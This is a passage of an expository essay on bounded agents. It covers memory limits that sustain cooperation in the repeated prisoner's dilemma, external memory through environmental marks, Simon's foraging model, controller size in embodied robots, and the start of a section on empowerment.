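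Suppose the two play ten rounds, and both know this. No rounds follow round 10, so both defect in it. In round 9, both know that they will defect in round 10 whatever happens now, so cooperating can't earn a later reward, and both defect again. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to round 8 and so on back to round 1. Each player ends up with 10 points, although both could have had 30 by cooperating in every round.

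In game theory, a strategy is an agent function for a game, and a pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. As Neyman explains in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, in every equilibrium of this game, both players defect in every round. People in experiments, however, cooperate at least some of the time.

A finite-state machine can play the game by treating the other player's moves as its observations. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. The table shows what various strategies earn in ten rounds against tit-for-tat.

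| Strategy against tit-for-tat | States needed | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 13 |
| Defect from round 6 on | 6 | 23 |
| Defect from round 9 on | 9 | 29 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 30 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 30 |
| Defect only in round 10 | 10 | 31 |

The only way to score more than 30 points is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. Tit-for-tat responds the same way in each of those nine rounds, so the player can keep track of the round only through its own state. If it were in the same state in two of the nine rounds, it would repeat the same loop and cooperate forever. Defecting in round 10 therefore requires a different state for each round, or ten states in total.

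A player with nine states can't do this. It could defect one round earlier, but it would then get only 29 points, because tit-for-tat defects in reply. According to the University of Illinois course slides *Rationality and Complexity*, two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium if both players have at least two states but fewer than there are rounds. Each then gets 30 points instead of 10.

A smaller memory couldn't help the coin tester in this way. In a fixed environment, an agent with fewer agent functions to choose from can at best do as well as before, since all of them were also available with the larger memory. In the game, the limit stops both players from waiting until the last round to defect, which removes the reason to defect in round 9. A player who secretly acquired a tenth state would still gain a point by using it. If both players had ten states and knew it, this pair of strategies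 would no longer be an equilibrium.

A small memory has no such benefit when the players' interests are opposed. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if they match while the other wins if they differ. A player with n states can choose a random sequence of n moves and repeat it forever. An opponent with enough states can identify the sequence and win every round from then on. But Ben-Porath proved that, as n grows, the opponent gains essentially nothing unless its number of states grows exponentially with n. If that number grows slightly faster than 2ⁿ, the opponent can nearly always win.

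### Players large enough to count

Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) showed that players can cooperate even when the limit on their states is far higher than the number of rounds. This matters because even a computer with a few bytes of memory can count to ten, so a result that required players who couldn't count the rounds would apply to few real players.

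The exact result is that, for any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both players have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium in which the players choose their strategies partly at random and each gets within 1/k of the cooperative payoff. With k = 10 and the payoffs above, each gets at least 2.9 points per round, with memories of up to T¹⁰ states.

By Neyman's account, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1994) needed to limit only one of the two players. That player's number of states must grow with the length of the game, but more slowly than any exponential function of it. The other player may have any larger number. An unlimited player will still defect in the last round, but the limited one can't exploit this by defecting in the round before, so the backward induction stops there. Their result for the Prisoner's Dilemma also covers other two-player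 games with rational payoffs, as long as the outcome in question gives each player more than that player could secure alone.

In these equilibria, a player could count the rounds if it had nothing else to remember, but the strategies require it to remember other things. The Illinois slides describe the method as an exchange of business cards. Each player opens with a random series of moves, which serves as its card, and the players then even out any difference in points this caused. After that, they cooperate for a while, prove that they still remember both cards by playing a series of moves that combines them, and repeat these two steps until the game ends. If either player makes a wrong move, the other defects for the rest of the game.

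A simplified case shows how the cards use up memory. The game has 1,000 rounds, and each player can have 100,000 states, a hundred times as many as it needs to count the rounds. A card of ten moves can take 1,024 forms. The player must remember which form it received throughout the loop, so it needs a separate copy of the loop's states for each form. A loop of 97 rounds therefore takes 99,328 states, nearly all the player has. To remember the card and also count to 1,000, it would need about a million.

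The player could forget a few of the possible cards and use the freed states to count the rounds when it receives certain other cards. But whenever it received a forgotten card, it would fail the first memory test and lose about two points in nearly every later round. In return, it would sometimes gain one point in the last round. The tests also reduce the payoff a little. With ten test moves in each loop, half of them defections on average, each player gets about 2.9 points per round.

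The method fails if the players have enough memory. A player that can distinguish every possible history of a T-round game needs 2ᵀ − 1 states, one for each point at which it may have to choose. For 100 rounds this is about 10³⁰. A player with that many states can store the card and the round number together, and no exchange of moves could fill its memory. Neyman shows that once both players' limits exceed some exponential function of T, the equilibria are the same as for unlimited players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players therefore defect in every round.

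These theorems show that cooperation is possible but don't predict that it will happen. Two players who always defect are still in equilibrium however few states they have, because neither can gain by cooperating alone. According to *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, when one player's limit on states is less than exponential in the number of rounds and both players have at least as many states as there are rounds, equilibrium payoffs in long games can fall anywhere from mutual defection to full cooperation.

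The business-card equilibrium is also fragile. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that cooperation of this kind usually relies on "exhausting" the players with a pattern so complex that following it takes all their computing power, and that noise makes the pattern collapse. In the example, one misread move in a memory test would end cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat is simpler and doesn't punish forever, but it is an equilibrium only between players that can't count the rounds.

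### Charging for states instead of capping them

In the table, always cooperating earns as much against tit-for-tat as tit-for-tat does, with one state fewer. A player under a cap has no reason to prefer the smaller strategy, since leaving a state unused doesn't raise its payoff. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) studies players who can have as many states as they like but prefer the strategy with fewer states when two strategies give the same average payoff. Their choice must also remain optimal at every stage of the game.

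Rubinstein proved that cooperation can't be the outcome of such a game. When two tit-for-tat players meet, both always cooperate, so neither ever enters its defecting state. A player with even the slightest preference for a simpler strategy will therefore drop that state and always cooperate, since this loses no points. But the threat of retaliation was what made defection unattractive to the other player, who can now defect every time and get 4 points a round.

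A cap on states thus helps cooperation by removing the states that a player would use to defect at the end, whereas a charge for states undermines it by removing the state that deters defection. *Finite automata play repeated prisoners dilemma with information* describes a similar effect in a simulation of the game with a fixed number of rounds, in which the more successful finite-state machines passed on their rules to the next generation. A population that began by defecting often came to cooperate, but cooperation broke down when the simulation penalised machines for their size. Penalising machines for how often they switched states did not have this effect. Two cooperating tit-for-tat players would never incur that penalty, because they stay in the same state for the whole game.

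Cooperation can also survive when using memory lowers a player's payoff. Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, studied infinitely repeated games with this penalty, in which players can choose their finite-state machine at random. They proved that the equilibrium payoffs include every payoff that the game allows and that gives each player at least what they could secure alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this includes the 3 points each that players get by cooperating.

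## Agents that find memory in their surroundings

A finite-state machine stores all its information about the past in its own state. Many agents also rely on marks outside themselves. For example, a reader who folds down the corner of a page doesn't have to remember the page number.

### One bit, or footprints

Suppose a walker going down a corridor should enter a storeroom once, at a junction halfway along, then step out and carry on to the far end. It can see only whether it is in the corridor, at the junction or in the storeroom. The junction therefore looks the same on both visits, although the walker should turn into the storeroom on the first and continue down the corridor on the second.

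If the walker follows a fixed rule based only on its latest observation, it either never enters the storeroom or keeps going back in forever. If it tosses a fair coin each time it reaches the junction, it enters exactly once in a quarter of its walks, and no other odds do better. With one bit of memory, it can enter exactly once on every walk. It starts in the state "not visited", switches to "visited" when it enters the storeroom, and turns in at the junction only if its state is "not visited".

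If dust covers the floor, the walker leaves footprints, so the junction is clean on the first visit and marked on the second. The rule "turn in if the floor is clean, walk on if it is marked" uses only the latest observation, so the walker needs no memory of its own.

Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, describe a similar problem. A cart travels back and forth between a loading place and an unloading place, and cannot see whether it is loaded. In between, the view is the same in both directions. The cart can solve the problem with one external bit that it can see, set and clear. In their experiments, setting and clearing the bit were extra actions that each took a time step. A designer can avoid the delay by combining every ordinary move with every possible setting of the memory, but each bit then doubles the number of actions. The walker makes footprints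 without any extra actions, but it can't clear them, so footprints would guide the cart for only one round trip.

### What counts as an artifact

*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) gives a general definition of an artifact. An observation o is an artifact of a different observation o′ if an agent that sees o must have seen o′ earlier. In the paper's example, a reader called Alice sees a folded page only after she has seen it unfolded. In the corridor, the marked junction is an artifact of the clean junction, as long as nobody else walks there.

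Their main theorem concerns a history H with m observations, which include an artifact and the earlier observation it guarantees. There is then a shorter sequence H′, with m − 1 observations, such that

I(next observation; H) = I(next observation; H′)

where I is mutual information. The shorter record predicts the next observation as well as the full one does. To prove this, Martin and colleagues delete the earlier observation. The information in H equals the information in H′ plus whatever the deleted observation adds. Since the artifact is still in H′ and reveals what the deleted observation was, the deleted observation adds nothing. Repeating this removes one observation for each artifact, provided the artifacts guarantee different observations.

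For example, the walker's history might be corridor, clean junction, storeroom, marked junction. The fourth observation reveals the second, so the first, third and fourth are enough to reconstruct the history.

The definition requires only that o′ occurred at some earlier time, but the proof also assumes that the artifact determines which time. The footprints do this if the walker always returns to the junction two steps after first reaching it, but not if the walker could stay in the storeroom for any length of time.

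The definition is also very broad. Even without dust, the storeroom is an artifact of the junction, because the junction is the only way in. And if every walk starts with the same view, any different view later guarantees that the walker has seen the first one. These artifacts shorten the record but don't help the walker decide what to do at the junction. The theorem is about predicting observations, whereas the walker needs a mark it can see when it makes a choice that depends on the past.

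Martin and colleagues therefore add a test based on performance. An agent externalises memory if agents of the same design would need more internal capacity to perform as well without the artifacts.

### A path through a grid

They applied this test to simulated agents searching for a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. Each cell had its own faint pattern of black and white pixels. The agent saw the three-by-three square of cells around it, 24 by 24 pixels in all, but not the walls, the goal or its own position. It received a reward of 1 only when it reached the goal, and then started again from the same place. On some grids a line marked the shortest route. The control was the same grid without the line.

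The simpler agents used linear Q-learning, which estimates the value of each move as a weighted sum of the pixels and adjusts the weights after every step. They had 16 to 576 weights per move. The others used DQN, the neural-network method from the Atari experiments, with two or three layers and 4 to 32 units per layer. The table gives the total reward of the linear agents, averaged over 30 runs.

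| What the agent can see | 16 weights | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Path 8 steps too long | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| Path that veers off before the goal | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
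| The agent's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

An agent that used 16 weights per move with the shortest path in view earned more than three times as much as one that used 64 without it. To match the smaller agent, an agent without the path would need more than 64 weights per move, and the smallest in the table that did so used 256. The path therefore seems to have replaced between 48 and 240 weights per move. Martin and colleagues conclude that it replaced at most 48, the difference between 64 and 16, but that figure looks more like a minimum.

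"Memory" here refers, unusually, to the agent's weights, which store what it has learned about which move is good in which place. Neither kind of agent keeps a record of earlier observations when it chooses a move. In general, an agent needs 169 weights per move to give each of the 169 cells its own value. When the path is in view, a few pixels that show which way the line runs are enough. The path replaces learned knowledge of a route, rather than a record of one event as the footprints do.

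Linear agents with less capacity also saw less of the image. An agent with 16 weights saw only the central 4 by 4 pixels, while one with 576 saw the whole image. The path may therefore have partly made up for the limited view. The DQN agents always saw the whole image, and the path reduced the capacity they needed by less. A three-layer network with 16 units per layer averaged 4,313 with the shortest path, compared with 4,179 for one with 32 units per layer and no path. That difference is smaller than its standard error.

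Linear agents could also use paths that didn't lead to the goal. With 256 weights, they scored 8,292 on the grid with a random path and 6,842 on the grid without one. They can't have done this simply by following the path. Perhaps the path made it easier to tell places apart.

The evidence that landmarks help is weaker. It comes from comparing an agent with 256 weights and landmarks to one with 400 weights and no landmarks, but without a path, the 400-weight agent happened to do worse than the 256-weight one. When both agents have 256 weights, the advantage from landmarks is small enough to be due to chance.

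The same problem affects the experiment in the last row of the table, the only one where the agent made its own marks. Each move left a few dark pixels between the old cell and the new one, and these gradually disappeared. The agent was not rewarded for leaving or following a trail. The trail raised the average score at all five sizes, but the claim of a saving again rests on an agent with 256 weights and a trail beating one with 400 weights and no trail. The agent with 576 weights and no trail did slightly better than either smaller agent with one. So there is good evidence that these agents can use marks already on the grid, but much less that their own trails can replace internal capacity.

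### Where the agent ends

The walker in the dust has no memory if we count only the walker as the agent, and one bit if we also count the floor. Peshkin and colleagues use both descriptions, calling the memoryless part the "internal agent" and that part together with its memory bits the "entire agent".

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that the boundary of a person sometimes extends beyond the body. In their example, Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries, and he finds the museum by looking up its address. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he looks up the address, because the notebook does for him what memory does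 for Inga. They regard Otto himself as a system made up of a body and a notebook.

Clark and Chalmers don't extend this to everything a person might look up. Otto rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it is relevant, can easily get at its contents, and trusts what he finds. He also accepted the information when he wrote it down, though they are less sure this condition is necessary. A guidebook he consults once would not count.

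Simon moved the boundary in the opposite direction. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial*, he describes an ant walking home across a beach. Its path is complicated because the beach is full of ridges and pebbles, and a simple creature heading for the same home might take a similar route. Simon suggested that human thinking is also simple, and that most of its apparent complexity comes from the environment. People remember a vast amount, which seems to contradict this, so he proposed to view this store of information "less as part of the organism than as part of the environment" to which the organism adapts.

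In 1955, the only properties of an agent that Simon counted as part of its environment were fixed limits, such as an animal's top speed. Here he also places memory outside the agent, although the agent keeps changing it as it learns. On his view, what remains inside is a small set of properties that limit how thought can adapt to a problem. This makes even Inga's memory part of her surroundings, so Simon draws the agent's boundary more narrowly than Clark and Chalmers, who count Otto's notebook as part of him.

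The limit on an agent's performance can depend on whether its surroundings count as part of its memory. A tester with five internal states that must decide whether a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 or 0.4 will be wrong at least 16.5% of the time in the long run. If the tester can also place a pebble on the left or right of the table after each toss and look at it before the next, the tester and pebble together have ten states, and Hellman and Cover's lower bound on the error rate falls to 2.5%. Their theorem still holds, but the state count must include the pebble. The number of internal states is therefore an incomplete description of an agent's memory unless we also know what the agent can mark and later observe.

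Martin and colleagues describe a limited agent by its internal states, its rule for choosing actions, and a fixed filter that determines which signals from the environment reach it. If the filter hid the dust, the walker would need its bit again. Moving the boundary between agent and environment also changes which signals count as observations, and therefore any measure of the information that observations carry into actions.

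### When someone else can change the marks

A notebook can get lost, and anyone who finds it can read or alter it. Clark and Chalmers reply that internal memory is vulnerable too, since a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain or she might have too much to drink. In their view, what matters is that the information is normally available when the agent needs it. Both kinds of memory are sometimes out of reach, as when Otto is in the shower or Inga is asleep.

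Martin and colleagues judge their artifacts by three criteria for external memory: it must improve the agent's decisions, it must be changeable, and some process must select what is relevant. The criteria come from *Externalized memory in slime mould and the extended (non-neuronal) mind* (Sims and Kiverstein, 2021), which applies them to an organism without a nervous system. A slime mould leaves a trail of slime as it moves and uses the trail to navigate. According to Aeon's *What can slime mould teach us about biological memory*, these trails usually cover ground where the mould has already eaten the food, so the mould could use them to avoid searching there again.

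The second criterion requires a memory to be changeable, so being erasable does not disqualify a mark. The fading trail on the grid meets this criterion but the fixed paths do not, and Martin and colleagues accept that the criteria may need refining. None of the three criteria specifies who may change or read a mark, though the first excludes a mark that others alter so often that it makes the agent's decisions worse.

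A mark that others can read may help or do harm, depending on who reads it. Ants benefit from following scent trails that other ants laid to food. But a player in matching pennies who wrote down each move in advance would lose every round to an opponent who read the note.

Martin and colleagues also trace the criteria to Michaelian (2012), who argues in *Is external memory memory?* that external memory is not memory. He points out that human memory fails most of the conditions that Otto's notebook meets. People store things they don't believe, forget much of what they store, and often check a memory before trusting it. He proposed weaker conditions that both could meet, but found these inadequate too, because human memory reconstructs the past and helps people imagine the future, whereas a notebook is meant to preserve its contents unchanged. So even an artifact that meets such criteria may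 not be memory in his sense. This doesn't affect what a limited agent can do, since the walker can follow the same rule whether or not the footprints count as memory.

The walker can make mistakes when its marks are unreliable. If a draught wipes out its footprints during one storeroom visit in ten, it sometimes goes in again, and makes 1.11 visits on average instead of one. If another walker has already left footprints at the junction, the first walker never enters the storeroom, which is a worse mistake. A marked junction then no longer guarantees that the first walker has seen it clean, so it is no longer an artifact under the strict definition. With the draught alone, the marked junction is still an artifact, because the walker finds footprints only where it has already been. But a clean junction no longer shows that the storeroom visit is still to come, and the definition doesn't cover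 what the agent can infer from the absence of a mark. Martin and colleagues leave to later work marks that give only partial information. A walker that stores the bit internally makes neither mistake, but it needs a second state.

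## A foraging organism and a six-legged robot: what the body allows

An agent's senses, limbs and energy store limit what it can find out and do, often before its computing power or memory runs short. Simon's *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), a sequel he had announced in 1955, describes an imaginary organism that does little except look for food.

### Searching a branching maze

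The organism lives in a branching maze, where d paths lead from each point to new points. A small proportion, p, of randomly scattered points hold enough food for a meal. The organism moves one point at a time, sees every point up to v moves ahead, and can store enough energy for H moves.

The organism follows a short rule of exploring at random until it sees food, then going straight there to eat, and resting when it has energy to spare. Miłkowski writes in *Models of Environment* that Simon acknowledged his account resembled Grey Walter's robots, small machines that roamed the floor and responded to light.

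To work out how likely the organism is to starve, count the points it sees. The paths branch d ways at each of the v steps ahead, so each move brings dᵛ new points into view. The organism also needs v moves to reach food at the edge of its view, so it has to see some within its first H − v moves. The probability that it reaches its next meal is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^((H − v) × dᵛ)

Here p and d describe the environment, while v and H describe the body.

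### What one more step of sight is worth

In Simon's example, one point in 10,000 has food and ten paths lead on from each point. The organism sees v = 3 moves ahead and can store energy for H = 103 moves. Each move reveals 10³ = 1,000 new points and has a 9.5% chance of revealing food. In H − v = 100 moves, the organism sees 100,000 new points. The chance that none of them has food is about 1 in 22,000, so its chance of surviving to its next meal is about 0.99995. Simon put the chance of starvation more roughly at 1 in 10,000.

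| Organism | Points seen in time | Chance of starving before the next meal |
|---|---|---|
| Simon's example (v = 3, H = 103) | 100,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| One more move of storage (H = 104) | 101,000 | 1 in 24,000 |
| 33 more moves of storage (H = 136) | 133,000 | 1 in 600,000 |
| One more step of sight (v = 4, H = 103) | 990,000 | 1 in 10⁴³ |

Storing energy for one more move gives the organism one more look at the maze, which raises the number of points it sees from 100,000 to 101,000. If it can instead see one step further, each look covers ten times as many points. It gets one fewer look, because food at the edge of its view is now four moves away, but it still sees 990,000 points. To see that many with its original eyesight, it would need to store energy for 993 moves instead of 103.

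The formula covers only the time between two meals. Over 1,000 meals, the organism in Simon's example has about a 4.4% chance of starving at some point. Storing enough energy for one more move lowers this chance to 4.0%, while seeing one step farther makes it negligible.

Sight helps this much only because the maze keeps branching. On a flat square grid, an organism that sees every cell within v steps and walks in a straight line uncovers 2v + 1 new cells per move, which is seven with three steps of sight and nine with four. An extra step of sight then helps as much as about 27 extra moves of storage, compared with 890 in the maze. An organism that wanders on a grid uncovers even fewer new cells because it keeps crossing ground it has already seen, whereas every path in Simon's maze leads somewhere new. *Simon’s satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version of the model,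 also shows that both vision and fairly direct movement matter when food is rare.

### Getting by without a utility function

Every heap is a full meal, so the organism has no reason to compare heaps. It satisfices by taking the first one it sees. Simon concluded that a theorist need not give such an organism a utility function. He also thought the organism could meet several needs without working out how much of one to give up for another. If it needs water as well as food, for example, it can keep a separate store of each and search for whichever is running low.

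The numbers in his example support this. The organism first sees food after about ten moves on average, and a meal sustains it for 103 moves, so it has plenty of time to look for water or rest. When a move reveals food, there are two or more heaps only about one time in twenty, and then any of them will do.

But the formula applies only if each point has an independent chance of holding food. Suppose the same amount of food lies in clumps of 100 neighbouring points, which come into view together. Each move then reveals ten groups of points, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of holding food. After 100 moves, the organism has had only 1,000 independent chances of finding food instead of 100,000, so it starves before its next meal about 90% of the time.

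An organism that went back to where it last ate would do much better when food was clumped. It would need some memory for places, but still no utility function. Scarcity is a bigger problem for Simon's claim. If one point in 100,000 had food, again scattered independently, the organism would starve before its next meal 37% of the time. Suppose it then saw food down one path and water down another, with enough energy to reach only one. If water was common and food was rare, going for whichever store was lower could be fatal, because the organism might choose water that it could probably have found later. To choose well, it would have to weigh how likely it was to find each again, which is close to the calculation Simon wanted to avoid.

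So the claim holds where food is common enough, and spread evenly enough, that almost any heap the organism finds will keep it alive. Simon's model shows that a simple rule would be enough in such a place, but not that real animals live in one.

### Motor commands that make no difference

Simon's organism can follow a simple rule because its surroundings supply enough food. A controller can also be simple because the body limits how many distinctions it has to make. *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015) works out how large a controller has to be to produce everything a given body can do in a given environment.

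The model divides the loop between controller and world into three steps. The sensors turn the state of the world, w, into a reading, s, with probability β(w; s). The controller turns the reading into a motor command, a, with probability π(s; a). The command then produces a new state of the world, w′, with probability α(w, a; w′). The body counts as part of the world here because the controller interacts with it only through readings and commands. The body and its surroundings fix β and α, so learning can change only π, an agent function that uses only the latest reading.

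An observer who watches a robot walk sees its body move, not the signals inside it. Montúfar and colleagues therefore define behaviour as the way the world changes from w to w′, which has the probability

Σ β(w; s) π(s; a) α(w, a; w′), summed over all readings s and commands a

If two controllers give the same result for every w and w′, they produce the same behaviour, even if they send different commands.

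For example, suppose the robot's corridor has a wall at each end. Its sensor reads "left wall", "open" or "right wall", and its commands are left, right and stay. A fixed rule assigns one command to each reading, so there are 3³ = 27 rules. But left and stay have the same result at the left wall, as do right and stay at the right wall, so the rules produce only 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 different behaviours. A controller that never pushes against a wall can follow only 12 of the rules, but those 12 produce all the behaviours.

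Montúfar and colleagues also allow random choices, so they count the numbers that a designer can set independently. With three readings and three commands, a table of probabilities has six such numbers, two for each reading, because the three probabilities for a reading must add up to 1. Only four of them affect how the robot moves, one at each wall and two in the open. This count of four is what they call the embodied behavior dimension, d. In general, a table for |S| readings and |A| commands has |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers, while

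d ≤ rank(β) × rank(α)

rank(β) counts the readings whose probabilities vary independently as the state of the world changes, and rank(α) does the same for the effects of the commands. For the corridor robot, the bound is 3 × 2 = 6, so it isn't exact.

In most bodies, d should be far smaller than the size of the table. A robot's knee can move only to a neighbouring position in one time step, whatever the command. Sensors also overlap. One example in the paper is an agent with two eyes in a maze of 400 cells. Each eye has eight possible readings, depending on which sides of the cell have walls, so 64 pairs of readings are possible, but only 15 occur because both eyes respond in the same way to walls to the north and south.

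In the last part of the argument, Montúfar and colleagues prove that a table with at most |S| + d non-zero entries is enough for any possible behaviour. For the corridor robot, that is 3 + 4 = 7 of the nine entries, the ones left after crossing out the two pushes against a wall.

### Sixty-five hidden units

Their controller was a conditional restricted Boltzmann machine, a kind of neural network in which every unit is either on or off. Input units encode the sensor reading, output units encode the motor command, and hidden units connect the two. The units switch on at random, with probabilities that depend on the strengths of the connections, so the same reading can lead to different commands. Each hidden unit can account for one non-zero entry in the table. A network with m hidden units can therefore come as close as the designer likes to every behaviour if

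m ≥ |S| + d − 1

Montúfar and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot with six legs and two joints in each leg. They divided each joint's range into 16 positions, each encoded by four on-off units, so the network had 48 inputs and 48 outputs. Their formulas imply that the network would need at least 8 × 10²⁶ hidden units to be able to follow every rule from readings to commands, regardless of the body.

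They needed only one way of walking, the tripod gait, in which three legs support the body while the other three swing forward. They recorded the robot for 100,000 time steps as it walked in this way, and dropped the rarest sensor readings until 80% of the data was left. That left 63 different readings. From the way each reading and command led to the next reading, they estimated that d was 3. The predicted size was therefore

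63 + 3 − 1 = 65 hidden units

They then trained 100 networks at every size from 1 to 100 hidden units and tested each network ten times. For each size they used the best of the 1,000 runs, because they wanted to know what a network of that size could achieve, not how well training usually worked. As the networks got larger, the best distance approached the original gait's 20.6 metres in 30 seconds, levelling off close to the predicted 65 hidden units.

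This is good evidence that 65 hidden units are enough, which is all the theorem guarantees. It is weaker evidence that a smaller network wouldn't be enough, because Montúfar and colleagues used a standard training method and didn't try to improve it. With a better method, a smaller network might have made the robot walk just as well. The prediction also depends on the 80% cut-off. They chose it before they had the walking results, but keeping more of the data would have added readings and raised the predicted size.

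The drop from 10²⁶ to 65 also exaggerates the body's contribution, because most of the drop comes from requiring one gait instead of every possible behaviour. To guarantee every behaviour of this body, the theorem requires more hidden units than there are readings, and there are 16¹² readings (about 2.8 × 10¹⁴) if all combinations of joint positions can occur. Even for the single gait, the 63 readings account for nearly all of the predicted size. That number is not far above the 50 time steps in one cycle of the gait, and a repeating gait needs only a small table on almost any body.

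The simulated body was also fairly passive. It was 4.4 metres long and weighed only 2 kilograms, and each leg was strong enough to lift the whole body. Inertia therefore hardly mattered for this gait, and the motors could move the legs much as the controller directed.

The robot's posture did replace a memory of its last few commands, much as footprints replaced the walker's one-bit memory. The original gait came from a program that ignored the sensors and sent each motor a repeating wave of 50 commands, so it had to keep track of time. The trained network had no clock or memory, but it could still send the commands in the right order because the joint angles indicated how far the stride had progressed.

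### Walking with no controller at all

Some bodies can walk without a controller. In 1990, Tad McGeer described a passive dynamic walker, a purely mechanical device with humanlike legs. On a slope, gravity swings its legs forward one after the other, and it walks down. Montúfar and colleagues point out that human walking works partly in the same way. A person has to control the leg while the foot is on the ground, but the forward swing comes mostly from gravity. In a 2014 draft of their paper, they call this compliance, meaning that a system exploits its physical constraints to reduce the effort of control.

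The passive walker is the limiting case of their formula. It has no commands to choose among, which is the same as having a single command that never changes, so |A| = 1 and |S|(|A| − 1) = 0. The embodied behavior dimension is also 0. The walker needs no computation, but it has only one agent function and therefore only one way to move from any given start. It has no way to stop or turn on command, and on level ground it would soon stop because gravity would no longer supply energy.

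Robots whose controllers specify every movement are at the other extreme. *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality* describes the philosopher Andy Clark's comparison of people with Asimo, a walking robot made by Honda. Asimo needs about sixteen times as much energy to walk as a human does, although it is shorter and lighter. Clark attributes this to its controller, which holds every joint at a precisely calculated angle. The comparison can't isolate that cause, because muscles and electric motors also differ in many other ways, but it does show that overriding the legs' natural motion may take more energy as well as more computing.

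### Fewer behaviours, and less to compute

An agent's morphology, the shape and materials of its body, makes some behaviours impossible. Simon's organism can't turn towards food that is four moves away, however good its program is, because none of its observations depend on that food. A robot's knee can't jump from one end of its range to the other in a single time step. Morphology also removes the need to compute some of the behaviours that remain. The corridor robot doesn't have to work out whether to push against a wall or stay still, and a person doesn't have to calculate the path of a swinging leg.

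The same physical fact can limit what an agent does and make some of its commands have the same effect. The wall, for example, stops the corridor robot from leaving the corridor and makes two of its commands have the same effect. A designer who wants a small controller can therefore look for a body that gives as many commands as possible the same effect without ruling out any behaviour the agent needs. The right body depends on the environment. The passive walker's legs suit a slope, but an agent that also has to climb stairs needs motors and a controller.

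Animals have a strong reason to save computing in this way. *Embodiment and Its Influence on Informational Costs of Decision Density* notes that the human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, so any reduction in what an animal must sense and decide is an advantage. Montúfar and colleagues take the same figures as a strong indication that cheap control is common in nature. The figures seem to show only that a large brain uses a lot of energy, which would favor simpler controllers but doesn't prove that they evolved. Migrating birds are a closer test. They have smaller brains than related species that don't migrate, and Sol and colleagues suggested in 2010 that the energy demands of migration could explain this. But a smaller brain doesn't by itself show that the body does anything the brain would otherwise have to do.

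Simulated evolution allows a more direct test, because the experimenter can hold the controller fixed. In a 2014 experiment that Montúfar and colleagues describe, Auerbach and Bongard gave evolving machines a simple controller and varied the environment. In complex environments, selection favoured more complex bodies. This result fits the idea that a body can make up for a simple controller, but the experiment doesn't measure how much computation a given body saves.

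### Whether a body computes

Researchers often call this saving morphological computation, because the body does work that a controller would otherwise do by calculation. *How and to what end may consciousness contribute to action?* applies this idea to Walknet, a neural network that steers a six-legged walker over unpredictable ground using only mechanical sensors. The paper treats the body and the environment as "crucial elements of the computational system", because the network relies on the body's geometry for results it would otherwise have to compute.

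One objection is that calling this computation stretches the word. Predicting a stone's path down a hill would take a long calculation, but nobody thinks the stone has done that calculation. A passive walker's leg swings according to the same laws of motion. If a physical process counts as computation whenever a program could do the same job, then nearly everything computes, and the word no longer distinguishes a brain from a pendulum.

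*Neurodynamical Computing at the Information Boundaries of Intelligent Systems* recounts the philosopher Tim van Gelder's 1995 proposal that even cognition could be understood through the timing and interaction of continuous processes instead of through computational metaphors. His best-known example was the centrifugal governor of a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, two spinning weights rise and close a valve, which slows the engine down. An engineer could replace the governor with a device that measures the speed, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve, but the governor keeps the speed steady without following this sequence of steps.

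Defenders of the term can reply that the saving is real and measurable, whatever one calls it. The corridor robot needs 12 rules instead of 27, and we can check this without deciding whether the walls compute. Montúfar and colleagues take roughly this approach. They say the field has no sufficiently conclusive definition of morphological computation, and they measure the size of the controller instead.

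This reply justifies the research, but it doesn't justify calling what the body does "computation". A controller may need fewer parts because the body performs a calculation or because the body makes the calculation unnecessary, and the controller is the same size either way. The term is easier to defend when someone sets a physical system's inputs and uses its response as an answer. For example, a shopkeeper who puts two parcels on a balance is using it to compute which is heavier. The legs of a passive walker would not qualify because nobody reads an answer from them, although they spare a controller just as much work.

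## A mouse in a row of rooms: measuring influence and adaptability

The corridor robot has 12 different behaviours between its two walls, but this count doesn't show its influence or adaptability. Empowerment measures how much the robot's moves affect what it later sees, and plasticity measures how much what it sees affects its moves. Both are measured in bits, and a limit on the agent can lower either of them.

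### Thirteen cells

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, wanted a measure of control that didn't require a designer to write a new utility function for each case. In 2005 they proposed treating the path from an agent's motors to its sensors as a communication channel. The agent puts in a series of actions, the world changes, and the sensors register the result. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, or the most information that the actions can carry:

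empowerment = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Oₙ), over all probabilities for the series of actions

Here I is mutual information, n is the number of steps, and Oₙ is the observation after the last step. The agent picks the whole series in advance and doesn't react to anything on the way.

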